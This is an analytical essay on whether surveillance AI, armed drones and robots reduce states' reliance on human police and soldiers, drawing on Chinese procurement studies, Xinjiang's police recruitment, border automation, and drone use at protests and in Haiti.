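One large study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), tested both links, from unrest to purchases and from purchases to police hiring. The researchers searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with public-security bodies, which ranged from local police and border units to "smart city" offices. In one 2018 contract, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers compared these contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news reports recorded across China between 2014 and 2020.

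When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, public-security agencies there signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter. That is an increase of 0.2 standard deviations, in places that averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

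Rapid economic change, for example, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest they could attribute to the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather on a given day, but gives the police no separate reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

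It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because places that expect trouble buy more, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. The researchers therefore looked at weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it brought less where the police had already bought more AI. A stock of AI contracts one standard deviation larger cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. The basic estimate for AI alone is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a loose standard, but it is firmer in some versions with more controls. It also barely changed when the researchers allowed for recent police hiring, so extra recruits probably don't fully explain the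 calm.

Beraja and colleagues found that police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of new hires went to desk jobs instead of patrols. They suggest that the software can take over some patrol work, but that people still have to analyse its output.

This is evidence that machines can reduce a state's demand for police, but it is far from showing that police were becoming dispensable. It covers new recruits, not the size of the force. The prefectures in the study hired about 59 police a year on average. If one of them cut its intake from 60 to 45 while 40 officers retired, its force would still grow. The jobs that became scarcer were patrol jobs, and refusal to follow orders has mattered more in other roles. Budgets could also explain the drop in hiring, since a department that has just spent heavily on software may have less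 money for recruits.

AI purchases also reduced unrest, so the hiring result does not show whether departments hired fewer officers because software was doing the patrolling or because there was less unrest to police. The researchers do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability.

The contracts also date from before the police could buy capable humanoid robots or use large language models to sift reports, so the study is partly out of date. Repeating the study with contracts from the 2020s could test whether the fall in hiring has spread from patrols to other jobs. The new study would need to include purchases by provincial governments, which the main analysis leaves out. The omission matters most in Xinjiang, where the provincial government signed almost 40 per cent of public-security AI contracts.

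### Xinjiang's recruitment drive

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people. In the 2010s its government built one of the world's most intrusive surveillance systems and hired police faster than ever before. Zenz's testimony to the US Congress, which draws on research with James Leibold, reconstructs the police hiring from job advertisements.

The drive began after riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in July 2009. Local forces could not restore order, and Beijing flew in nearly 30,000 paramilitary and special police from 31 cities. Xinjiang then advertised 17,352 security jobs in three years, twice as many as in the three years before. From 2014 it also expanded its use of technology. Regional investment in information technology rose from 5.1 billion yuan in 2013 to 13.6 billion in 2016. By 2016 Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras,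 with 1,000 people to watch them around the clock.

Police recruitment in Xinjiang rose sharply at this point, when it should have slowed if cameras had been replacing police. In the 12 months after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security posts, against 64,505 in the whole preceding decade. About 86 per cent of the new recruits were assistant police, who work on contract below the regular force. Between January and September 2017, Xinjiang advertised about 300 assistant posts for every 100,000 residents, compared with about seven in Guangdong, a rich coastal province with a large technology industry.

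Most of these people went to "convenience police stations", small posts that stood every 300 to 500 metres in the densest parts of cities such as Urumqi and Kashgar. Jamestown Foundation's *Chen Quanguo*, also by Zenz and Leibold, estimated that Xinjiang had about 7,500 of them, or one for every 3,100 residents. Advertisements sought around 12 assistants per station, which would come to 90,000 people and account for most of the recruitment. Station staff patrolled, ran checkpoints, watched camera feeds, inspected identity cards and searched phones for suspicious content.

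The machines created much of this work. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her identity card and looked into a camera at a shopping-mall checkpoint in Xinjiang in 2019. An alarm sounded, and the guards who ran the equipment pulled her aside. The scanner could identify her, but it needed the guards to stop her. A state that adds thousands of such scanners also needs thousands more guards, at least until it has another way to stop people.

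Xinjiang shows that heavy spending on surveillance is poor evidence that a state is becoming less dependent on people. An analyst who saw only the technology budget in 2017 might have concluded that Xinjiang was automating its police, when it was expanding the force at record speed. The case does not prove that surveillance equipment always raises the demand for police. Chen wanted more of both, so his policy may have driven both increases without either affecting the other.

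The pay also suggests that the government badly wanted recruits. According to the Jamestown article, assistant police jobs in 2017 paid an average of about 4,700 yuan a month. That was 13 per cent below the average for public institutions and larger companies, but about 50 per cent above the average in the rest of the region's private sector. The jobs came with pensions and medical insurance, usually required no degree, and in 27 per cent of cases offered the same terms as formal government employment. Many recruits were Uyghurs. In three recruitment rounds in Kashgar, which may not be typical, they made up 83 per cent of those hired.

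Zenz cites several accounts of minority officers whose superiors threatened them with detention in re-education camps if they tried to resign. A government still needs human enforcers if it raises pay to attract them and uses threats to stop them from leaving.

### How solid is the headcount?

Xinjiang does not publish police numbers. The best-known estimate, 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017 compared with 212 nationally, is a reconstruction. Zenz and Leibold started with an assumed force of 21,480 in 2007, added 75 per cent of the posts advertised from 2008 to August 2017, and subtracted 3 per cent a year for departures, which gave a total of 112,886 officers.

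The share of posts filled is the least certain of these assumptions. In the Jamestown article's samples, assistant police intakes filled 86 per cent of places in 2016 but only 63 per cent in 2017, and some intakes for convenience stations filled about 40 per cent. If Xinjiang filled 63 per cent of the police posts from Chen's first year instead of 75, the estimate would fall to about 430 per 100,000. That is still twice the national figure, so the broad conclusion holds. The national figure may itself be too high, because the estimated 2.625 million officers it is based on, in a population of about 1.39 billion, come to about 190 per 100,000.

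The estimate also excludes the People's Armed Police, a national paramilitary force that deals with riots, according to *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus, 2023), a guide from the Uyghur Human Rights Project. Estimates of that force's strength in Xinjiang range from 70,000 to 200,000. The count also omits the police and militia of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state-owned conglomerate with its own paramilitary organisation. A government would call on these forces against a large uprising, so even a perfect count of the ordinary police would leave out much of the evidence on whether it still needs human enforcers.

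### What has happened in Xinjiang since

Visitors to Xinjiang have described a lighter police presence on the streets. An Associated Press reporter who made two trips there found that the armoured personnel carriers and nearly all the razor wire had gone, along with many of the cameras, checkpoints and police stations (Taipei Times, 2021). A traveller interviewed in Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp into tourist paradise* (2024) saw checkpoints between cities and face scanners in parks and markets in 2019. In 2023 they were gone, although police still registered the traveller on arrival at Yarkant's railway station.

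Meanwhile, purchases continued. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies security threats, found government documents from 2024 and 2025 that refer to American and Taiwanese technology in data-centre projects across Xinjiang. Staff numbers and purchases had once risen together, but now the region appeared to be still buying machines while staff numbers were no longer rising, which might signal that machines were replacing people.

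That conclusion would be premature, because nobody outside the government knows whether the people who used to staff the checkpoints lost their jobs or moved to others. Carrdus was still relying on the 2017 estimate at the end of 2023. The available evidence suggests that officials kept using a great deal of human labour out of sight. QOSHE's *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, a repost of a *Foreign Policy* article, reports that Ma Xingrui, who replaced Chen in December 2021, abolished the most visible police tactics. But in early 2023, local authorities received quotas for short-term detentions. Officials searched ten years of residents' lives for offences as small as missing a flag-raising ceremony. Village committees summoned people who refused work assignments to daily meetings that could last until two or three in the morning.

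Much of this account comes from one former policeman, Zhang Yabo, who served in the Hotan area until late 2023, although other witnesses described a similar wave of arrests in Urumqi. Chinese state media portray the same closeness between police and residents more favorably. *Glimpse into the daily work and life of police officers in Xinjiang* (Lu, 2024) profiles an officer assigned to a village of 439 households who hoped to get to know every resident.

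Mass imprisonment, which has little to do with machines, could also explain the emptier checkpoints. The *Foreign Policy* article cites official statistics showing that courts in Xinjiang sentenced more than half a million people to prison between 2017 and 2021. A government that has locked up so many of the people it feared, and frightened the rest, needs fewer police on street corners. In the formula, *W* fell, and imprisonment probably reduced it at least as much as cameras did.

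National policy does not suggest that Beijing regarded local police as surplus either. China Change's *China's Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023) describes a programme for 2023 to 2025 to strengthen police stations and extend a Xinjiang-style network to every rural village and urban block, following a similar plan for the previous three years. The ministry was therefore spreading the most labour-intensive part of the Xinjiang model years after facial recognition went on sale.

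### What purchase records can reveal

Machines differ greatly in how they affect the need for enforcers. The first question is whether a state has bought a showpiece or a fleet. Trade fairs are full of showpieces. Euronews' *Inside Milipol Qatar, where drones and robots take on security* (2026), a sponsored feature on a security exhibition in Doha, shows a remotely operated robot for dangerous places and a drone that carries traffic lights. Exhibitors bring what they hope to sell, so these displays are evidence of what suppliers offer, not of what Gulf police forces own.

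Police announcements need similar caution. Dubai's police introduced a robot officer in 2017 that could take crime reports and fine payments, and a senior officer said that robots would make up a quarter of the force by 2030. The promise is useful mainly because its date and number let forecasters check it against staffing and purchases. New York's police, a force of more than 30,000 officers, experimented with robots on a small scale. They stationed a leased robot, accompanied by officers, in the Times Square subway station in September 2023 and withdrew it within about five months. They also bought two robot dogs for $750,000.

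A larger order came in November 2025, when the robot maker UBTech announced a contract worth 264 million yuan, about $37 million, for humanoid robots to work at border crossings in Guangxi, next to Vietnam. Their planned jobs included guiding travellers and patrolling. The order is too large to be just a publicity exercise, but its price is a poor guide to how many guards the robots might replace, because the contract may also cover software, training and support. A forecaster would want to know how many robots arrived, how many hours they worked and whether the crossings then hired fewer people.

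Less eye-catching equipment may have more effect on daily work. China Daily's *High-tech methods refine border checkpoint work* (2026) reports that officers at the Mukang checkpoint in Yunnan, near a major drug-producing region, use a "smart inspection system" to screen vehicles and passengers. Gao Yanping, who began work there in 2007 and returned in May 2026, remembered repeatedly bending down to look under vehicles, handling more than a tonne of cargo a day and working shifts of up to ten hours. The new system evidently saves officers some of that labour, but only the checkpoint's staffing figures could show whether it has also reduced the number of officers.

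Whether the machines are armed matters more than whether they look like people. A camera drone can help officers find a crowd but cannot disperse one. Drones with tear-gas launchers and ground robots with weapon mounts could do part of a riot officer's job. But a state may buy such machines and leave them in a warehouse for years, so purchases alone don't establish how they are used.

Follow-on contracts help show whether equipment is in use or in storage. Machines that work every day wear out batteries, motors and sensors, so a growing fleet should generate orders for spare parts and repairs. Ammunition orders are even stronger evidence, because crews use up ammunition in training as well as in operations. Regular orders for cartridges that fit a particular robot would suggest that someone is practising with it. A purchase of 50 armed robots with ammunition, spare parts and training looks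 much more serious than a purchase of 500 with none of these.

Repeat orders show that a buyer found the first batch useful. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report that a subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for systems that identify palm prints and fingerprints for Hong Kong's police. This points to lasting demand, but for a technology that helps officers identify detainees after someone has arrested them.

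The most useful record would link a purchase to staffing. A tender might require a system that lets one post operate with four guards instead of ten, or a budget might move money from salaries to equipment. Such a document would be nearly direct evidence that machines were replacing people, and it would give earlier warning than any staffing series because it would appear before the headcount changed.

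### Why headcounts fall without machines

South Korea's low birth rate explains much of both the fall in its military headcount and its growing interest in automation. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to roughly 450,000, while the number of 20-year-old men fell by about 30 per cent. In response to this shortage, the military plans to rely more on sensors and less on guards. It has experimented with machines on the frontier with North Korea for years, including a sentry gun that Samsung's defence arm unveiled in 2006.

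A forecaster can estimate how much demographic decline alone should shrink a conscript force, because everyone who will turn 20 in 2040 has already been born. Only a larger fall needs another explanation. South Korea's army shrank by less than its supply of young men, so there is no excess fall to explain.

Machines bought to cover a labour shortage are still relevant. *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that states could lose their dependence on people through ordinary procurement, which includes purchases like these. South Korea's purchases are weak evidence about domestic repression, because it is a democracy and its frontier guns face a foreign army. An autocracy with the same birth rate might buy similar machines for its borders and later use them for domestic repression.

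Russia's police have shrunk for a different reason. In 2024 the interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, put the shortfall at about 150,000 officers. Police pay had fallen behind what the army and civilian employers offered during the war in Ukraine. The state wants to fill these jobs and cannot, which suggests that it still needs human officers. A ministry may also authorise more posts while the number of serving officers falls, so the number of serving officers is the better measure to track.

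The shortfall is also weak evidence about the forces that would face a mass uprising. In 2016 Russia moved its riot police from the interior ministry to a new National Guard that answers to the president. The country could run short of ordinary police while the units that matter most in a crisis stayed at full strength.

Governments can also reduce the official headcount by giving police work to people who do not count as police. Liaoning Province's *Regulations on Auxiliary Police* (2023) define auxiliaries as staff who support the police but lack police status and come under a separate quota. The definition excludes security guards, volunteers, and village and school patrols, so even a combined count of officers and auxiliaries would miss many of the people who keep watch. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*, assistant police in Xinjiang earned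 less than regular officers and in theory had no enforcement powers of their own. A department that replaced ten regular officers with fifteen assistants would look smaller in a count of regular officers while employing more people.

Police headcounts can greatly understate the number of people involved in enforcement. Urumqi's "grid management" system divided the city into 6,281 zones and assigned police, assistants and volunteers to patrol each one. Zenz cites an estimate that 86,000 people took part. That is equal to three-quarters of the estimated police force for the whole of Xinjiang. Companies supply further labour that no police roster includes. Technicians at China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary support surveillance, for example, and C4ADS found that the subsidiary ran at least four data centres in the region and held contracts with the Production and Construction Corps.

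A reorganisation can cause a sudden fall in a force's reported spending that could be mistaken for a sign of automation. China's reported spending on the People's Armed Police fell 40 per cent, from 205.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 123.6 billion in 2019. This was most likely because the government had just moved border and guard units to the Ministry of Public Security, and firefighters to a new emergency ministry. A forecaster who sees a sharp fall in one force should check whether another grew at the same time.

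### What the data allow

No public dataset records both enforcers and machines for most countries over time. The best attempt to map the enforcers is the State Security Forces dataset, introduced in *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021). It covers 375 forces in 110 countries and tracks how each was commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. Because it includes paramilitaries and militias as well as armies, it can show when a ruler shifts work from one force to another. But it covers only 1960 to 2010, before police had armed drones or useful facial recognition. It can help establish how much headcounts varied in the past, which is a baseline for judging recent falls, but not whether machines caused those falls.

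Official statistics have gaps where they would be most useful, because the regimes with the strongest reasons to hide the size of their security forces are also among those forecasters most want to watch. Forecasters should not treat missing figures as falling headcounts, but they have reason to look more closely when a government stops publishing its figures.

Purchase records are often easier to find than headcounts, because officials have to tell companies what they want to buy. Tatlow and Feng describe a 2026 C4ADS study that drew on 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Such records can show plainly what a purchase is for. One phrase in them, "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm", specifies an ethnic target and implies that someone will respond when the alarm goes off.

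Even a collection this large does not by itself establish a trend. The Inner Mongolian records run from 2013 to 2026, while those from Xinjiang cover less than five years, so the larger total for Inner Mongolia does not mean that it bought more. C4ADS searched for terms that Chinese security agencies commonly use, so it could have missed a robot listed under an unfamiliar name, and secret military orders may not appear in the records. In a count of contracts, a box of cables and a regional surveillance platform are one purchase each.

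Job advertisements can partly substitute for missing headcounts, and in some ways they are better. A government can keep its total number of police secret, but to recruit 100,000 people it has to tell them where to apply. The advertisements also appear months before the recruits start work, and they describe the job. Xinjiang first advertised for staff to watch video feeds in 2014 and for internet monitors in 2015, then for tens of thousands of people to patrol and run checkpoints. A forecaster who collected such advertisements alongside tenders for machines could see which tasks a state was still trying to hire people for. If a regime kept buying armed robots but stopped advertising for riot police, while its population and budget held steady, that would be a far more specific warning than a fall in total police numbers.

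## Armed machines at protests, at borders and in internal security operations

Deploying an armed machine is much better evidence than buying one, because it shows what the state will use the machine for and how many people have to cooperate. A drone over a crowd may carry a camera, a gas canister or a bomb. A person may steer it throughout, approve its choices or do neither. Deployments can be ranked by how much of the decision to use force is left to the machine.

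### A ladder of deployments

| Deployment | What the machine does | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed observation | Films a crowd, follows people, broadcasts orders | Every enforcer who would have to act on the pictures |
| Remote-controlled less-lethal weapons | Drops tear gas or fires stun grenades when an operator decides | The operator, the commander, and the officers who make arrests and hold the street |
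| Remote-controlled lethal weapons | Shoots or explodes when an operator decides | The operator, the commander and the crews who arm the machine |
| Machine selection with human approval | Proposes targets, which a person accepts or rejects | The person who approves, perhaps with only seconds to decide |
| Force without approval of each use | Fires when a sensor or trigger meets preset conditions | Only the people who order, install, arm and maintain the machine |

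Police use less-lethal weapons to hurt people or drive them away without intending to kill them. Some victims die anyway, for instance when a gas canister hits someone on the head.

Whether a regime could survive its enforcers refusing orders depends on who could still refuse, how many such people remain, and whether machines have replaced enforcers or accompany them. Weapons that fire without human approval are not enough to show that a state has almost stopped needing enforcers, because it can wire a fence to fire by itself and still employ tens of thousands of guards. A state that has a person fly every drone can need only a few dozen pilots.

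Human approval can also be a weak check on machines that select targets. The best-known account comes from war. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army's Lavender software had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that one intelligence officer spent about 20 seconds on each target. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts checked targets independently. If the officer's account is right, the people who approved strikes could refuse, but they had little time or information to decide whether they should.

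### Tear gas from the air

Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones over Gaza in March 2018, around the start of the protests along the barrier known to Palestinians as the Great March of Return. The drones could reach people whom officers could not safely approach, but they did not replace the soldiers, including snipers, who lined the barrier. A UN commission of inquiry found that soldiers had killed 183 people at the protests with live ammunition by the end of the year, and each of those shots required a soldier willing to fire. The soldiers also regarded the protesters as hostile foreigners, so the case is weak evidence of how troops behave when they have to confront people from their own communities.

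In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers who were marching from Punjab towards Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. The farmers flew kites to tangle the rotors. The drones could drive people back for a while, but police kept the marchers out of Haryana by closing the highway at Shambhu with concrete blocks, spikes and a large force of officers and paramilitaries. The farmers then camped on the road for 13 months, until police from Punjab moved in on foot in March 2025, detained their leaders and cleared the camps.

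The Israeli army tested a different kind of machine in and around Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. In 2022 it mounted a remote-controlled launcher above a checkpoint in the city, and later that year two turrets stood on a watchtower over the nearby al-Arroub refugee camp. These weapons could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software from the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, locks onto a target and tracks it, while a soldier at a screen decides whether to fire. Such a launcher is close to selecting its own targets, and a software update could let it do so without any change visible to outsiders. The machines probably kept a few soldiers out of range of stones, but hundreds of others remained in Hebron and still made the arrests.

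The most recent case comes from Albania, where protesters had spent about 170 days demanding the resignation of the prime minister, Edi Rama. On 28 November 2026 thousands of them clashed with police in the capital, Tirana, according to ABC News' *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (2026). Sula's *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (2026) reported that police dropped tear gas from drones for the first time. They also used water cannon and ordinary gas grenades. *Shikoni pamjet* (2026), from 24 Orë, an Albanian news site critical of the government, reported almost 2,000 officers on duty. The drones worked alongside human officers and did not end the unrest quickly. Heute's *72 Verletzte! Eskalation bei Protesten in Albanien* (2026) reported 72 people injured over the weekend.

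Much of the early evidence was video on social media, and the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) noted that officials had not confirmed the use of gas drones. Wreckage is harder to dispute than video. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* includes a photograph of electronics from a drone that came down during the protest. The board bears the serial number 304 and the name Specrys, which the newspaper links to an Israeli maker of tear-gas equipment. The number doesn't show that the company has made 300 such devices, because serial numbers don't have to start at one. But investigators can search customs records and tenders for the name and number to link a deployment to a purchase that the government never announced.

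Police drones had already appeared at the Tirana protests as unarmed observers. Gashi (2026) reports in *Rrëzohet droni i policisë* that one crashed on a central boulevard in October and that officers went in to recover it from protesters. At most about two months later, the same police force was dropping gas from the air. The move from unarmed observation to remote-controlled weapons need not take years, because a police force that already has pilots and spare batteries and regularly flies drones over crowds needs only a new attachment.

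Headlines can make unarmed drones sound like weapons. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that French police used drones "against" demonstrators on 5 November 2026, to help disperse a crowd after a protest had officially ended. French police have been legally allowed to fly camera drones over demonstrations since 2023, and the report is consistent with police using drone footage to direct officers on the ground.

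Tear-gas drones are weak evidence that a regime is ceasing to need enforcers. Police in India and Albania, both of which hold contested elections, have used them with large numbers of officers nearby, so the likelihood ratio for their use is probably not much above 1. The evidence would be far stronger if gas drones dispersed a crowd without riot police to back them up, particularly if the crowd then stayed away.

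### Borders: East Germany and Gaza

A state can use force without a person approving each use, even without computers. From about 1970 East Germany fixed tens of thousands of SM-70 devices to the fences along its border with West Germany. Each held explosive and about a hundred steel fragments, and went off when someone disturbed a trip wire on the fence. No guard had to decide to shoot a fellow citizen, which was an advantage for a state that could not rely on all its border guards. More than 2,000 of them fled to the West over the decades.

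The SM-70 nevertheless did little to reduce the number of people needed to guard the border. East Germany kept more than 40,000 border troops, who patrolled, staffed watchtowers, answered alarms and maintained the devices. If most of them had refused to serve, people could have cut the wires or climbed over once the charges were spent. The state also needed some of its most trusted enforcers to protect the devices themselves. In 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner who had moved to the West, twice crept up to the fence and removed a device. When he returned for a third, a Stasi commando shot him dead.

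East Germany removed the last of the devices in 1984, under West German pressure, and its guards kept the border closed for another five years. An analyst who tracked only the level of automation would have seen it reach the highest level and then fall, though the regime's dependence on people barely changed.

The guns on the Gaza barrier came closer to replacing soldiers. From about 2008 Israel installed remotely operated machine guns in towers along it. Soldiers in control rooms, many of them young female conscripts, watched the camera feeds and could fire once a commander gave permission. A few operators could therefore cover a long stretch of fence, although any of them could refuse to fire. In 2021 Israel completed an upgrade costing about $1.1 billion that added sensors and an underground wall. Confidence in the barrier made it easier for the army to station troops elsewhere, and shortly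 before the attack of 7 October 2023 the army moved two commando companies from the Gaza area to the West Bank.

Hamas began that attack by disabling the machines with small drones, which dropped explosives on cameras, communications masts and gun towers. Thousands of attackers then crossed the barrier at dozens of points, and too few troops were nearby to make up for the loss of the guns. At the Nahal Oz base, the attackers reached the control room and killed or abducted more than 20 of the base's surveillance soldiers. About 1,200 people died in the whole attack.

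A troop cut shows at most that commanders believe automation works. Treating the army's thinner deployment as proof that machines could replace soldiers would have repeated the army's own mistake. Even the commanders' belief can be hard to infer from a cut, because the army had other reasons for this one. It thought Hamas did not want a major war, and it needed soldiers in the West Bank. A ruler could make the same error at home by dismissing riot police after successful trials of the machines, which would leave the regime more vulnerable if it lost them in the first hours of an uprising.

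The failure is only a partial guide to domestic unrest. The guns at Gaza faced outwards, like South Korea's sentry guns, and the force that defeated them had trained to do so and brought drones and explosives. An unarmed crowd might not have got through. But an uprising joined by a few defecting army units could have the same skills, and a regime would most need its machines when soldiers defect.

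### Haiti's drone task force

Haiti's government has used lethal drones in its own capital on a far larger scale than in any of the protest cases. The UN estimated that gangs held about 90 per cent of Port-au-Prince by mid-2025. On 1 March 2025 police raided a stronghold of Jimmy Chérizier, the gang leader known as "Barbecue", and local sources described drones carrying explosives. A special task force formed two days earlier carried out the raid, according to JURIST's *Haiti police launch raid on Port-au-Prince gang stronghold* (2025).

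The task force answers to the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reported that it operates outside the normal oversight of the National Police. A year after the first raid, the government had still not told international bodies what the task force's mandate was or who belonged to it, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. The task force includes contractors from Vectus Global, which is run by Erik Prince, the founder of the American military contractor Blackwater. Coto (2025) reported for the Associated Press in August that Vectus would soon deploy nearly 200 people from various countries under a one-year deal.

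Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, in a report that Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) quotes. Another 738 people were injured. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. Attacks rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January, according to IntelliNews. The deadliest operation killed 57 people.

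The number of deaths per drone is less clear. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) put it at about eight, compared with the usual one in Ukraine, but this treats every operation as one drone. Paton Walsh and Hu's CNN report, *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs* (2026), put the total at over 2,000 strikes by October 2026. That is roughly 100 a month, compared with about 13 operations a month in the period Human Rights Watch studied. Unless the pace changed enormously, a typical operation involved several drones, and the deaths per drone may be close to the Ukrainian figure.

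The civilian share is also uncertain, because it depends on who decides whether each person killed belonged to a gang. In September 2025 drones struck a party attended by gang members in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood. Sources collected by Small Wars Journal give figures from three to eight for the number of children killed. In the first quarter of 2026 the UN counted 69 people from the general population, including five children, among the victims of drone strikes.

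#### A small group, with a pilot for every drone

Even with these uncertainties, Haiti shows that a small group can apply lethal force on a large scale. The operation had nearly 200 contractors and an undisclosed number of Haitian police officers. In less than 11 months, its drones killed almost seven times as many people as Israeli soldiers did with live ammunition at the 2018 Gaza protests. The targets and rules were different, but the Haitian operation also needed fewer people to agree to take part.

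Those people also had unusual reasons to obey. A foreign contractor has no relatives in the neighbourhoods under attack and does not expect to live under Haiti's next government. If ordinary Haitian police officers had refused to fire on a district, the strikes could have continued as long as the task force's members were willing. This resembles the small loyal guard with powerful machines described earlier, except that the government hired much of it from abroad.

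By hiring foreign contractors, Haiti's prime minister came to rely less on the loyalty of thousands of police officers and more on Vectus, its employees and the US government, any of which could end the campaign. Contractors can go home when their pay stops, and Vectus needed a licence from the US State Department to export its services to Haiti. The American ambassador confirmed that the company had received one.

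Human pilots control these drones until they explode, using headsets that show the drone's view, according to Il Post. Each strike needs a pilot who sees the target and chooses to continue, so the pilot can refuse every time. Other people have to prepare the explosives, which is dangerous. In August 2025 a drone exploded by accident at a police base and killed two officers, according to Reuters (2026), and three soldiers from El Salvador later died while handling one of their own drones.

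Police on the ground do much of the remaining work. Officers in the Bel-Air district went door to door, supported by explosive drones, according to interviews by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group. The Miami Herald described a raid in which security forces spent two hours in a house linked to Chérizier and a neighbouring property before blowing them up. In the hills of Kenscoff, Paton Walsh and Hu watched contractors attack gang positions from helicopters while drones exploded amid gunfire. Prince told them that gangs had destroyed a police truck every week until faster air support stopped the attacks. By that account, the drones made police officers more effective and more willing to go out, so the drones complement human enforcers.

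According to Small Wars Journal (2025), Prince wrote in March 2024 that just 100 capable police advisers, working with what was left of local police units, could roll back the gangs. He later deployed nearly twice that number, with drones and helicopters, and aimed to open key roads within a year. Eighteen months after the contract, gang checkpoints still blocked the route from Port-au-Prince to the northern city of Cap-Haïtien.

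In September 2026 the UN said that security operations had helped to stop the gangs expanding in the capital and had cleared some areas, including downtown. A cleric told Il Post that drones had helped police to take a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, but that soldiers and police were too few to stay in the neighbourhoods they had recently captured. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), a UN News report on July to September of that year, describes the consequence: gang members whom earlier operations had driven out of Bel-Air and La Saline gradually returned.

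The Global Initiative found that gang leaders also adapted by moving constantly, digging underground shelters and surrounding themselves with civilians, and that the drones had killed no major leader by March 2026. Unarmed protesters could not fortify buildings in the same way, so drones might clear a square faster than they could clear a slum. But a regime that killed protesters with drones would still need people to occupy the square afterwards.

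Haiti's drones are also aimed at armed gangs, many of which terrorise the population, not at political opponents. Some Haitians who would be horrified by strikes on a demonstration may welcome strikes on gangs that extort them, and pilots may feel the same. The case shows what a few hundred willing people can do with cheap remote-controlled weapons, but it offers much less evidence about whether they would be willing to attack peaceful protesters.

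The use of explosive drones has begun to spread. Salvadoran troops arrived in Haiti with their own at the end of October 2026. The UN-backed Gang Suppression Force told Il Post that it flies only reconnaissance drones. A forecaster could watch whether the Salvadoran government, which already uses its army for domestic policing, later keeps explosive drones for operations at home.

### Permission as an indicator

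Police usually need authorisation before they can openly use an armed machine, through a law, a department policy or a new chain of command. These changes leave documents, which would be among the best early warnings available if they reliably appeared before the machines were used.

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. Police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and killed him. It was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone, and the department had no policy on armed robots. Commanders improvised the weapon in an emergency, using a robot they had bought to save lives, so an observer tracking purchases or rules would have had no warning.

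A 2021 California law requires police to get elected officials' approval for their policies on military-style equipment. San Francisco's police proposed a policy that allowed robots to use deadly force when lives were at risk and no other option would work. The city's Board of Supervisors approved it in November 2022, then reversed itself a week later after public protests. The police had no armed robots at the time, so the proposal was a leading indicator of what the department wanted and gave opponents time to stop it.

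The argument has since moved to state and national law. In June 2026 Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that legislators had little time left to regulate armed police machines (*Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*). By the end of November Guariglia was setting out what a ban should contain (*Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, 2026). Federal aviation law forbids dangerous weapons on drones without the regulator's permission, and North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, so Guariglia goes too far in writing that no laws protect Americans from police who enforce the law with armed drones and robots. But North Dakota's ban left police free to add tear gas or Tasers, and neither law covers a ground robot like the one in Dallas.

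#### Whether the Geneva talks reach policing

International rules are further off and may not apply at all. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

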